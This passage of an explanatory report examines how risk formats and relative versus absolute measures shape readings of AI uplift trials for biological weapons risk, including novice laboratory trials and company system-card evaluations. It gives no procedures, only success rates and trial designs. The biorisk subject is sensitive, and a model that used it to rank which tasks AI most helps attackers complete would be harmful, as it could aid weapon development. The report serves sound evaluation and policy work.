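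The same risk seemed largest when written as "1 in X", followed by "X in 1,000", "X in 100" and a percentage. For risks of 1% or more, people rated the risk about 30 points higher as "1 in X" than as a percentage, about 13 points higher as "X in 1,000" and about 10 points higher as "X in 100". The researchers worried that people who saw a percentage might just move the slider that percentage of the way along, so they gave another group an 11-point scale. The results differed only for the 20% risk.

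"1 in X" also makes risks hard to compare because a bigger number means a smaller risk, as with the "1 in 200" and "1 in 500" in the Michigan survey. The guide for decision aids advises against using the format for any purpose. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) found the same exaggeration outside medicine, in how people perceive immigration growth, and suggests that the "1" may bring a single, identifiable person to mind.

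People also pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the size of the group they come from. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes an experiment in which people judged a risk of 1,286 deaths in 10,000 people (12.86%) to be worse than one of 24.14 deaths in 100 (24.14%). In another experiment, people choosing between medical treatments would accept up to a 37.1% chance of death when the risk was given per 100 patients, but only 17.6% when it was given per 1,000.

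The format can change people's estimates as well as their reactions to them. The COVID-19 researchers described five fictional people and asked participants to estimate each one's risk of dying. Participants gave the highest estimates when answering in percentages and the lowest when answering out of 1,000. Perhaps 50 in 1,000 feels like a lot, so people settle on a smaller number. The participants were members of the public, and experienced forecasters may be less susceptible. Still, anyone who collects forecasts of rare events should at least ask everyone in the same format.

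### Very low probabilities

Small percentages are easy to get wrong. The guide for decision aids, written by a panel of fourteen risk communication experts, gives an example in which 30 in 10,000 people have bowel cancer, then restates this as ".003%". The correct figure is 0.3%, a hundred times higher. A report on AI could contain the same kind of mistake.

Some psychologists have suggested that people either dismiss very unlikely events or think mainly about how bad they would be. If people dismiss them, absolute figures would be nearly useless for comparisons, because 3 in a million and 6 in a million would both look like zero. People would still notice a relative figure such as "doubled". Stone, Yates and Parker (1994), in *Risk Communication*, compared absolute and relative descriptions of low-probability risks. They found that people were willing to pay more for a safer product when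 they saw the relative figure, which doesn't show whether they should have paid more.

There is little evidence on how formats compare for very small probabilities. The lowest risk that participants rated in the COVID-19 format experiment was 0.1%, and the choice of format mattered least at that level. Assuming the same pattern holds for a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would be a guess.

### Counting an event that happens once

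Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.3% chance that somebody will deliberately start an epidemic next year. As a count, this becomes "3 in 1,000 years", but it is unclear what the 1,000 years are.

The 1,000 women in the screening example could be real, and a researcher could check how many had cancer, but nobody can observe next year 1,000 times. The last 1,000 years can't stand in for it, because nobody had modern biology for nearly all of that time. "3 in 1,000 years" could therefore make a judgement look like a historical record. It could also suggest that the next such epidemic is about three centuries away. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that statisticians have argued since the 1830s and 1840s over whether probabilities describe single events or only frequencies. A strict frequentist would object to "0.3%" as well as to "3 in 1,000 years".

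One reply is that the years can be imaginary. Weber and colleagues define natural frequencies to include both counts of real cases and "expected" frequencies, the counts that somebody would expect in the long run. The forecaster can imagine 1,000 equally likely ways for next year to go, 3 of which include the epidemic. The forecaster can then use nested counts, which fairly describe the forecaster's belief but add no evidence that it is right.

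A count can also refer to real forecasts instead of imaginary years. If a forecaster gives a 0.3% chance to each of 1,000 different events, about 3 of them should happen. Someone could check this in principle, but it would take an enormous number of forecasts. Even with 1,000 forecasts, if the true chance were 0.6%, 6 events would happen on average, but there would still be a 15% chance of seeing 3 or fewer (assuming that the events are independent). It is also unclear which forecasts to group together, because a good record on elections and wars might not tell us much about a forecaster's accuracy on biological attacks.

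The third option is to avoid repetition and compare the chance with something familiar. In the COVID-19 researchers' interviews, 7 of 8 people found a comparison with the risk from seasonal flu useful, but 5 of 6 found a comparison with the risk of accidental injury irrelevant. In their large survey, the flu comparison did not make the information clearer. For an epidemic, readers may also confuse how likely an event is with how serious it is, since a 0.3% chance that one person dies is less serious than a 0.3% chance of an event that kills thousands. Drawing one of 3 marked tickets from a box of 1,000 is a duller comparison, but it conveys only the probability.

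Imaginary years seem good enough for making the arithmetic easier, as long as the sentence makes clear that they are imaginary and whose judgement the number is. However, none of these replies gives better support for the 0.3% estimate.

### Wording that follows from this

Take an invented case. Forecasters think there is a 10% chance that somebody will make a serious attempt to start an epidemic next year. They think an attempt would have a 3% chance of succeeding without a certain AI model and a 5% chance with it, and that the model would not affect the number of attempts. A writer could put it like this:

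"Out of 1,000 possible versions of next year, the forecasters would expect 100 to include a serious attempt. Without the AI model, 3 of those attempts would cause an epidemic. With it, 5 would, an increase of 2."

Every number here comes from the same 1,000 years. The best denominator is usually the smallest round number that keeps all the counts whole, because people find small numbers easier to understand and remember. If one result in a report needs 10,000, the others should use 10,000 too. The denominator still affects how large the risk seems, but it affects every figure in a similar way. According to the guide for decision aids, printing the percentage next to the count doesn't seem to help.

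The baseline comes before the increase, so that readers don't blame the AI for all 5 epidemics.

The time period also has to be stated and kept the same throughout. The guide warns that people who hear only "a 10% chance" decide for themselves what it is 10% of. For instance, some patients told that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems think this means 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, when the doctor means 30–50% of patients who take the drug. With forecasts, people are most likely to confuse one year with several. A chance of 3 in 1,000 per year is about 30 in 1,000 over a decade if nothing changes. Comparing a one-year baseline with a ten-year figure for the world with AI would therefore make even a model that gave weapons makers no help appear to multiply the risk by about ten.

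## Relative and absolute results in trials of AI help

Uplift trials report their results in different units. Some give an odds ratio or a risk ratio, others a difference in marks or a count of mistakes. Restating the results in both relative and absolute terms changes which gains look largest. Several well-known multiples don't measure how much more likely success became.

### The "4.16 times more accurate" result

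In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of questions and tasks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered the written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task, with or without AI. The AI users could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

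The headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, like the interval around it (2.63 to 6.87). After a statistical adjustment, people without AI got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or about 18% of answers right, which is consistent with the paper's adjusted figure of "over 17%" for AI users. If AI had multiplied accuracy itself by 4.16, they would have got about 21% right.

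Accuracy actually rose about 3.4-fold, a gain of 12 percentage points. (With a baseline of exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives a risk ratio of 3.6, so the rounding matters a little.) The odds ratio is bigger because odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, and each extra right answer also means one fewer wrong answer. Accuracy is right answers divided by all answers, a total that doesn't change. The odds ratio overstates the rise in accuracy only modestly here because the baseline is so low.

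Converting the interval in the same way, and treating the 5% as exact, gives a range of about 2.4 to 5.3 times, or 7 to 22 percentage points. The lower end is still a clear gain, so the slip makes the effect look larger than it was, but there is still good evidence of an effect. The same paper uses percentage points elsewhere, for example when it reports that AI made step-by-step lists 22.3 points more common in people's responses.

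These percentages are also shares of answers, and most of the written answers came from the same ten people. The result means that novices got more questions right with AI, not that 3.4 times as many novices could do something they couldn't do before.

### Four tests ranked two ways

The individual tests show how much the choice of scale matters. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test contain practical questions about laboratory work, and people score on a question only if they select every correct option and no wrong one. Fragment is a coding task from the ABC-Bench set, and Long-Form Virology is a design task in several parts. The scores below are unadjusted averages from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

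| Test | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench Fragment | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 | −4.8 points |

The Virology Capabilities Test had the largest relative gain from AI but the third-largest absolute gain. The absolute gain on Fragment was nearly three times as large.

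The paper switches between the two rankings. It calls the gap on the pathogen test "even larger" than the one on the virology test, which is true in points. It then describes the pathogen gap as nearly fourfold, which is a smaller ratio than the virology test's 5.4. The introduction calls the fourfold rise on the pathogen test the most extreme case, although two other tests had higher ratios.

Neither scale shows whether the AI users became good at the test, but experts' scores provide a comparison. Experts without AI averaged 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. Novices with AI scored about 6 and 10 percentage points higher. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

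Long-Form Virology is the exception, with no significant difference between the groups. Everyone received the key scientific paper for the task, so the AI group had less of an advantage in finding information. The control group also scored so high that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.7. On another ABC-Bench task, everyone in both groups scored zero, so the difference is zero and the ratio is undefined. We can't tell from either figure whether AI would have helped with a slightly easier version.

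The 61-point gain on Fragment needs some caution as well, because only about 15 people attempted the task.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

It is easier to study how well people answer questions about laboratory work than how well they do the work. The largest public test of people doing the work is the trial by Hong and colleagues, most of them at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Its 153 novices came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Staff taught them safety and told them the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. The novices could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

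All participants took a four-hour class on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
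| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
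| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Hong and colleagues publish both the ratio and the difference for every task. This is good practice, partly because readers can then calculate the success rate without AI by dividing the difference by the ratio minus one. For virus production, dividing 6.3 percentage points by 0.535 gives 11.8%.

RNA quantification has the highest ratio in the table, but its gain in percentage points is smaller than those for cell culture, virus production and micropipetting. Cell culture has the largest gain in points but only the third-highest ratio. Someone who wanted to make AI look dangerous could accurately quote "58% more likely" for RNA quantification or "14 points" for cell culture.

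These intervals all include zero effect. The strongest sign of uplift comes from the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a difference of 17.2 percentage points with an interval of 1.5 to 31.8. But this comparison excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups may no longer be as similar as random assignment made them. It is also one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

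The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The time saved is another absolute measure, and it may be the more relevant one for someone who will eventually succeed.

### Nine successes and what they can rule out

The main result rests on nine people: 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without. The published interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9 points, comes from a method suited to small counts. The simple approximation isn't far off. It takes the standard error of the difference as

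√[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀],

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. That is 3.8 points here. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4 gives an interval from −8.8 to +6.1 points.

If one more person in the AI group had finished the central tasks, and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.23, turning a 21% fall into a 23% rise. The same change in the cell culture results would have raised the ratio only from 1.25 to 1.30. In both cases, the absolute difference would have changed by 2.6 percentage points.

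The reason is that a ratio divides by the baseline, so when the baseline is a handful of people, each of them counts for a lot. In the usual approximation, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀),

where a and b are the numbers of successes with and without AI. With 4 and 5 successes, the terms 1/4 and 1/5 dwarf the other two. Recruiting 150 people doesn't help much if only nine of them succeed.

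By this formula, the ratio for the main outcome is uncertain by a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, compared with 1.3 for cell culture. The absolute change is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way for the main outcome and about 15 for cell culture. The main outcome is therefore the trial's least precise result on the relative scale but one of its most precise on the absolute scale.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish the central tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 points or a ratio of 2.15. (Forecasters in a companion study also expected higher success rates than the trial found.) The trial ruled out a gain anywhere near 21.6 points, because the interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, but it did not rule out a ratio of 2.15, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Both can be true because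 doubling a 6.6% success rate adds only 6.6 points.

A trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI does provide uplift. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would be a rise from their baseline of 6.6% to about 12%.

They also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. The model treats the tasks as related, so a result on one informs the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

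The statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the central tasks together, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and in the model this outweighs the one-person gap behind the raw ratio. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally across tasks. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

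The pooled 1.42 also comes without a baseline, and it can't apply to all five tasks equally, since multiplying the 77.6% success rate at micropipetting by 1.42 gives 110%.

Counting only final successes may also miss some help. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the small effect on completion is a result for those models and the trial's novices.

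Two smaller laboratory trials provide little further evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. Even the people without AI did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, as did everyone else, which left little room for a ratio above 1. The trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten participants and found no significant difference either.

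### Marks are not success rates

All the Active Site figures are based on whether each person succeeded. In many other trials, people write plans and experts score them. Dividing one average score by another gives a number that looks like a risk ratio, but it doesn't compare people's chances of success.

The best-known case is the 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The control group averaged 25% of the marks, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4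 averaged 63%.

Anthropic reported the gains as 1.70-fold and 2.53-fold. In absolute terms, they are 17 and 38 percentage points of the available marks. Neither scale measures how many people produced a plan that would work. According to the card, every participant made critical failures. If a critical failure means that the plan would not have worked, nobody produced a working plan, with or without AI.

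An average mark of 25% can reflect very different success rates. If four people each earn a quarter of the marks, nobody has a complete plan. The average is also 25% if one of them earns full marks and the other three earn nothing, but then one in four has a complete plan.

The ratio of marks can also greatly understate the ratio of success probabilities. Suppose a project has ten essential steps, that people with AI get each one right 63% of the time and people without it 25% of the time, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting all ten right would be about 1% with AI and about 1 in a million without. A 2.5-fold gain in marks would then correspond to a 10,000-fold gain in the probability of success, though the absolute gain would still be only about one percentage point. Real steps aren't independent, and nobody knows how closely marks track the chance of carrying a step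 out, so the marks alone don't establish whether AI multiplies the probability of success by more or less than 2.5.

Another problem with ratios of marks is that they depend on how many easy marks the examiners include. If 15 of every 100 marks were for things that everybody got right, and Deloitte had left those out, the averages would have been about 12% and 56%. The ratio would have risen from 2.5 to 4.8, although nobody's plan had changed. The difference would have risen much less, from 38 points to 45. A success rate doesn't have this problem, because zero successes means the same thing in every trial.

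Because the control group scored 25%, the ratio also could not exceed 4. Even if everyone with AI had written a perfect plan, the trial could not have shown the fivefold gain that Anthropic had set as one sign of significant additional risk.

The ratio is also uncertain because the groups were so small. Anthropic gives each of the two averages as plus or minus 13 points. If the control average were 13 points too low and the Opus 4 average 13 points too high, the ratio would be 1.3. With both errors reversed, it would be 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that the second decimal place in "2.53" has little meaning.

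That September, Anthropic described the trial's result to a general audience in words rather than numbers, saying that people with the Claude 4 models got "much higher scores" and made fewer critical failures. It called text-based trials imperfect proxies, because a real attempt also needs materials, persistence and skills that are hard to write down. It also noted that a 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made with the internet alone.

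OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, reported its results as differences in marks. Examiners marked the participants' answers out of ten. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 marks higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students, and average completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 higher, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant.

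A gain of 0.88 out of ten sounds smaller than the same gain expressed as a multiple, and the size of the multiple depends on the starting mark. The gain is a 44% increase from a mark of 2 and an 11% increase from a mark of 8. On a percentage scale it is about 9 points, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4, but the two sets of examiners marked different work against different criteria. The difference in marks also has the ratio's main weakness, which is that it can't show whether anyone went from an unusable answer to a usable one.

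Few companies had published even this much by mid-2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July tally by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists one trial at Anthropic and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. It seems to leave out older work such as OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

### Counts of critical failures in 2026

Anthropic has since changed the measure it reports. In a late 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, it asked biologists with doctorates to write a virology protocol and summarised the result as a 1.97-fold gain. In the 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the result of a similar trial as the average number of critical failures. Examiners checked each protocol at 18 points, and a failure at any one would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

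The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and the ten in the Opus 4.5 trial had averaged 5.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Comparisons between the model versions are less reliable, partly because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours of work and the others had three.

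The relative change depends on whether critical failures or passed checks are counted, although the absolute difference is the same. People with Mythos Preview made an average of 2.3 fewer critical failures out of 18 than the Opus 4.6 group, a reduction of 35%. They passed an average of 13.7 checks, compared with 11.4 in the Opus 4.6 group, an increase of 20%.

Counting critical failures is still better than dividing marks, because it shows readers how far the protocols were from working. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. The success rate was zero in every group, so the risk difference was zero and the risk ratio was undefined. Reporting only the success rate would have left out a real improvement in the protocols, while reporting only "35% fewer failures" could have led readers to think that some of them worked. Anthropic adds that even with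 a perfect protocol, a large gap would remain between writing the procedure down and carrying it out.

The same card describes two other tests that produce neither a ratio nor a difference. In the first, more than a dozen experts questioned the model and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2. The steps on this scale aren't necessarily equal, so a rating of 2 doesn't mean twice the uplift of a rating of 1. In the second test, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. The examiners judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

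Anthropic's baseline is also unusual. According to the card, the company measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A fixed baseline keeps successive models comparable. If companies instead compared each model with the internet plus last year's AI, every release might seem to add only a little, even if the total increase over several releases was large. But a fixed baseline doesn't show how much a single release adds to what people can already use, which a regulator may want to know.

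By June 2026 Anthropic was describing a still stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, and its summary of risk findings judges that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". "Significantly" seems to mean "substantially" here, not "by more than chance would explain". This judgment is about people with money and expertise, whereas the largest trials have measured how much AI helps novices.

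## Applying a trial result to people with a different starting chance of success

The people in uplift trials are volunteers, and someone trying to make a weapon might be far less or far more likely than they are to succeed without AI. To estimate how much AI would help that person, an analyst has to assume that some measure of AI's effect stays the same when the starting chance of success changes. The usual candidates are the risk ratio, the odds ratio and the risk difference, and they can give very different estimates.

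### Three predictions from one result

In the trial by Zhang's team, AI raised novices' accuracy from 5% to about 17%. Those are shares of answers, but suppose for this example that they are people's chances of completing a task. The risk ratio is then 3.4, and the risk difference is 12 percentage points. The odds ratio below is the published 4.16. (The rounded percentages give 3.9, which would make the predictions slightly lower.)

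If the risk ratio is constant, the success rate with AI is the new baseline multiplied by 3.4. If the risk difference is constant, it is the new baseline plus 12 points. A constant odds ratio takes more work, because the analyst has to turn the baseline into odds, multiply, and then turn the result back into a probability. These steps simplify to

p₁ = OR × p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀).

For a baseline of 40%, that is 1.664 ÷ 2.264, or 73%.

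| What stays constant | Success with AI, baseline 0.1% | Success with AI, baseline 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio (3.4) | 0.34% | 136% (impossible) |
| Odds ratio (4.16) | 0.41% | 73% |
| Risk difference (12 points) | 12.1% | 52% |

Out of 1,000 people with a baseline of 0.1%, one would succeed without AI. If either ratio is constant, AI would add two or three successes. A policy reader who believed this would conclude that AI does little to make unskilled people dangerous, and would worry more about people who are already fairly capable. If the difference is constant, AI would add 120 successes. Beginners would then gain as much as anyone else, and because there are so many of them, the reader might want to keep the model away from the general public.

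For the more skilled group, a constant risk ratio gives a probability of success above 100%, as it does for any baseline above 29%. AI could still help skilled people, but it can't multiply their success rate by 3.4. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, points out that Cochrane and the medical guideline group GRADE both tell clinicians to combine a patient's own baseline with the relative risk, although this can produce the same impossible result.

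Applying an odds ratio never gives a chance of success above 100%. An odds ratio of 4.16 adds the most, about 34 percentage points, for people who start with a one-in-three chance, and less for people whose chance starts higher or lower. A reader who assumed that the same odds ratio applied to everyone would worry most about people who are partly skilled.

The two ratios give similar predictions at a baseline of 0.1% only because the trial's own baseline was low. In the eight-week laboratory trial, more than half of each group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratios were further apart. The published risk ratio was 1.25, and the odds ratio was about 1.8. At a baseline of 0.1%, these predict success rates of about 0.125% and 0.18%, so the gain is about three times as large with the odds ratio. An analyst applying the result of an easy task to people with very little chance of success therefore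 also has to choose between the ratios.

### Do ratios carry over better than differences?

Medical researchers have studied this question extensively, because doctors often treat patients whose risk is higher or lower than that of trial participants. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of blood pressure drugs that cut the five-year risk of a stroke by about 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 15 in 1,000 and in patients with a baseline risk of 200 in 1,000. The risk ratio was therefore about the same in both groups, but the risk difference was about 6 strokes prevented per 1,000 people in the first group and 80 in the second.

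According to Cochrane, relative effects are on average more consistent across trials than absolute ones, and odds ratios and risk ratios are about equally consistent. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022), the largest comparison, reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses (studies that combine several trials of a treatment). It estimated how much of the variation between trials went beyond chance. This share was larger for risk differences, the absolute measure, than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and smaller in 10% to 15%. The researchers offer this as supporting evidence only, partly because their measure can be inaccurate when trials are few or events are rare.

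Some of the older evidence that risk differences are less consistent across trials may reflect how the tests work. Earlier surveys counted how often a statistical test found that a treatment's effect differed between trials. Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, simulated a treatment that did nothing in one population and raised remission from 27% to 46% in another. The test detected the disagreement 47% of the time with risk differences but 35% with odds ratios. A survey of such tests would make risk differences look less consistent even though the disagreement was the same. Other examples can reverse the result, so Shrier and colleagues call the claim that risk differences are less consistent tentative at best.

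Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accept the point about the tests but say there are also theoretical reasons to expect odds ratios to vary less. Wang (2022) disputes those reasons in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*. An odds ratio can take any value at any baseline, so a constant odds ratio is always mathematically possible, but this does not show that real treatments have one.

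Colnet and colleagues make a theoretical case for the risk difference. To apply a trial's risk difference to a different group, researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, while other measures generally also require adjustment for characteristics that change the baseline. Researchers still have to know which characteristics change the effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the advantage also holds only over a limited range of baselines, because a 95% success rate can't rise by 12 percentage points.

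### The dispute over odds ratios

The most heated debate is about which ratio to use. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want researchers to stop using risk ratios. They imagine that 77% of people with lung cancer smoke heavily, compared with 58% of people without it, which is an odds ratio of 2.42. The risk ratio is 2.24 if 10% of the population has lung cancer but only 1.11 if 90% has it, although smoking is just as strongly linked to cancer in both cases. They also checked 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. They recommend measuring effects with odds ratios, then using the formula above to calculate absolute risks for whatever baseline the reader cares about.

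Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, object that Doi's team mixed trials of unrelated treatments, which could hide a pattern within each treatment. They compared trials within each of 40,243 meta-analyses and found that odds ratios tended to be higher in trials with lower baselines. In nearly half of the meta-analyses, the correlation between odds ratio and baseline was stronger than 0.5, whether positive or negative.

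Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a control group that happens to have unusually few events lowers the trial's measured baseline and raises its odds ratio. Some of the meta-analyses also had only three trials, and with three trials a correlation that strong occurs a third of the time even if the two quantities are unrelated. So the result gives good reason to doubt that odds ratios are always constant, but it probably exaggerates how much they vary.

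Doi's team defended their position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), calling the danger of misreading an odds ratio trivial compared with the risk ratio's failure to carry over to other baseline risks. In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), Xiao, Chu and colleagues call the team's argument circular because it assumes a constant odds ratio and then shows that the risk ratio varies. The lung cancer example does work this way. After examining another set of 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao's group concludes that neither ratio always carries over and that researchers should report how effects vary with the baseline.

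*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the point that an odds ratio can stay the same across very different baselines, whereas a risk ratio can't because it has an upper limit. That is true, and it means a risk ratio of 3.4 can't apply to people with a 40% baseline, since their chance of success would be 136%. But it doesn't show that the odds ratio stays the same for them.

When a trial mixes people of very different abilities, its overall odds ratio can also be smaller than the odds ratio within each group. In an invented example from Colnet and colleagues, a drug raises the rate of an outcome from 20% to 60% in women and from 0.6% to 3.5% in men. The odds ratio is 6 in each group but 3.9 in the whole population. If an uplift trial mixed strong and weak participants in this way, an analyst who applied its overall odds ratio to one type of attacker would predict too small an effect.

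### Skills are not drugs

All of the evidence above comes from healthcare. It shows that an analyst shouldn't assume that any measure stays constant, and it makes a constant ratio a reasonable first guess for a treatment. It can't show that the same guess is reasonable for AI help with a skill. Patients' baselines differ because of things like age and disease severity, while people's chances of completing a laboratory task differ because of training, equipment and persistence. AI might replace some of these but be useless without others.

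How well a trial result applies to another group depends a lot on why that group's baseline is low. Suppose a task requires both knowledge and a laboratory, and AI helps only with the knowledge. All the trial volunteers have a laboratory, and 5% succeed without AI and 17% with it. In another group, only 1 person in 50 has a laboratory, but the people are otherwise similar. Their success rates would be 0.1% without AI and 0.34% with it, exactly what a constant risk ratio predicts.

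AI might instead give some people a new way to succeed that doesn't depend on what they were lacking. Colnet and colleagues compare this kind of effect to Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived, however healthy they are. The survival rate with the game divided by the survival rate without it is therefore always 5/6. This reasoning goes back to the biostatistician Mindel Sheps in 1958. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extends it to treatments that make an outcome more common, using the example of penicillin, which causes a severe allergic reaction only in people with a particular susceptibility.

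For uplift, this means that AI multiplies the failure rate by the same ratio in every group. In Zhang's trial the failure rate fell from 95% to 83%, as if about one in eight of the people who would have failed had succeeded because of AI. If that share were the same in every group, the success rate with AI would be 12.7% at a baseline success rate of 0.1% and 47.6% at a baseline of 40%. For beginners, this fourth assumption implies about as large an increase in success as a constant risk difference does.

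The ratio of failure rates with and without AI stays constant across groups only under strong conditions. AI must never cause someone to fail who would have succeeded without it, and whatever makes a person able to benefit must be unrelated to that person's chance of success without AI. The second condition seems doubtful for laboratory skills, because someone who has never handled the equipment is probably also worse at following an AI's instructions. Huitfeldt and colleagues' framework also allows for a constant risk ratio for success when the lack of the intervention prevents the outcome, as in the laboratory example.

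*A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, divides patients into those who would live either way, those who would die either way, those whom the treatment would save and those whom it would kill. If the treatment kills nobody, the effect in the trial is the share of participants it saves. Similarly, an uplift trial's risk difference is the share of volunteers who would fail without AI and succeed with it, minus the share whom AI causes to fail. A trial can show a large effect because it recruited many people who were almost able to do the task, and the share of such people among attackers may be higher or lower.

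There is very little direct evidence on whether beginners or experts gain more. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, accuracy scores rose more for biologists with doctorates than for students, although one would expect students to gain more if AI mainly replaces missing knowledge. But neither gain was statistically significant. A more informative trial would recruit people with several levels of training, randomly assign access to AI within each level and compare the effects. It would need many participants at each level to give reasonably precise results.

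### When nobody knows the baseline

The case for reporting only a ratio is strongest when the baseline is unknown, disputed or secret, as it often is for attackers. Governments may have information about particular groups that they can't publish, and outside experts could easily disagree about the baseline by a factor of 100. A trial measures a ratio directly, in volunteers the researchers can count. Two analysts who disagree about attackers can still agree that AI multiplied the volunteers' success rate by 3.4, and an official can apply that ratio to a secret baseline without revealing it. If the ratio really is the same at every baseline, a bad guess about the baseline doesn't affect it.

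The ratio is enough for some purposes, such as comparing how much two models help the same group. If one model doubles the group's success rate and another triples it, the second helps more, whatever the baseline was.

But the trial measured the 12-point difference as directly as the ratio. The ratio is more useful for estimating the effect on attackers only if it carries over to them better than the difference does, and nobody has tested that for skills. Most decisions also need a baseline. An official deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to know whether "3.4 times" means 2 extra successes per 1,000 people or 120. Someone who finds the ratio alarming enough to act on is assuming that the baseline isn't tiny. Leaving the baseline out of the report hides that assumption and makes it harder to challenge.

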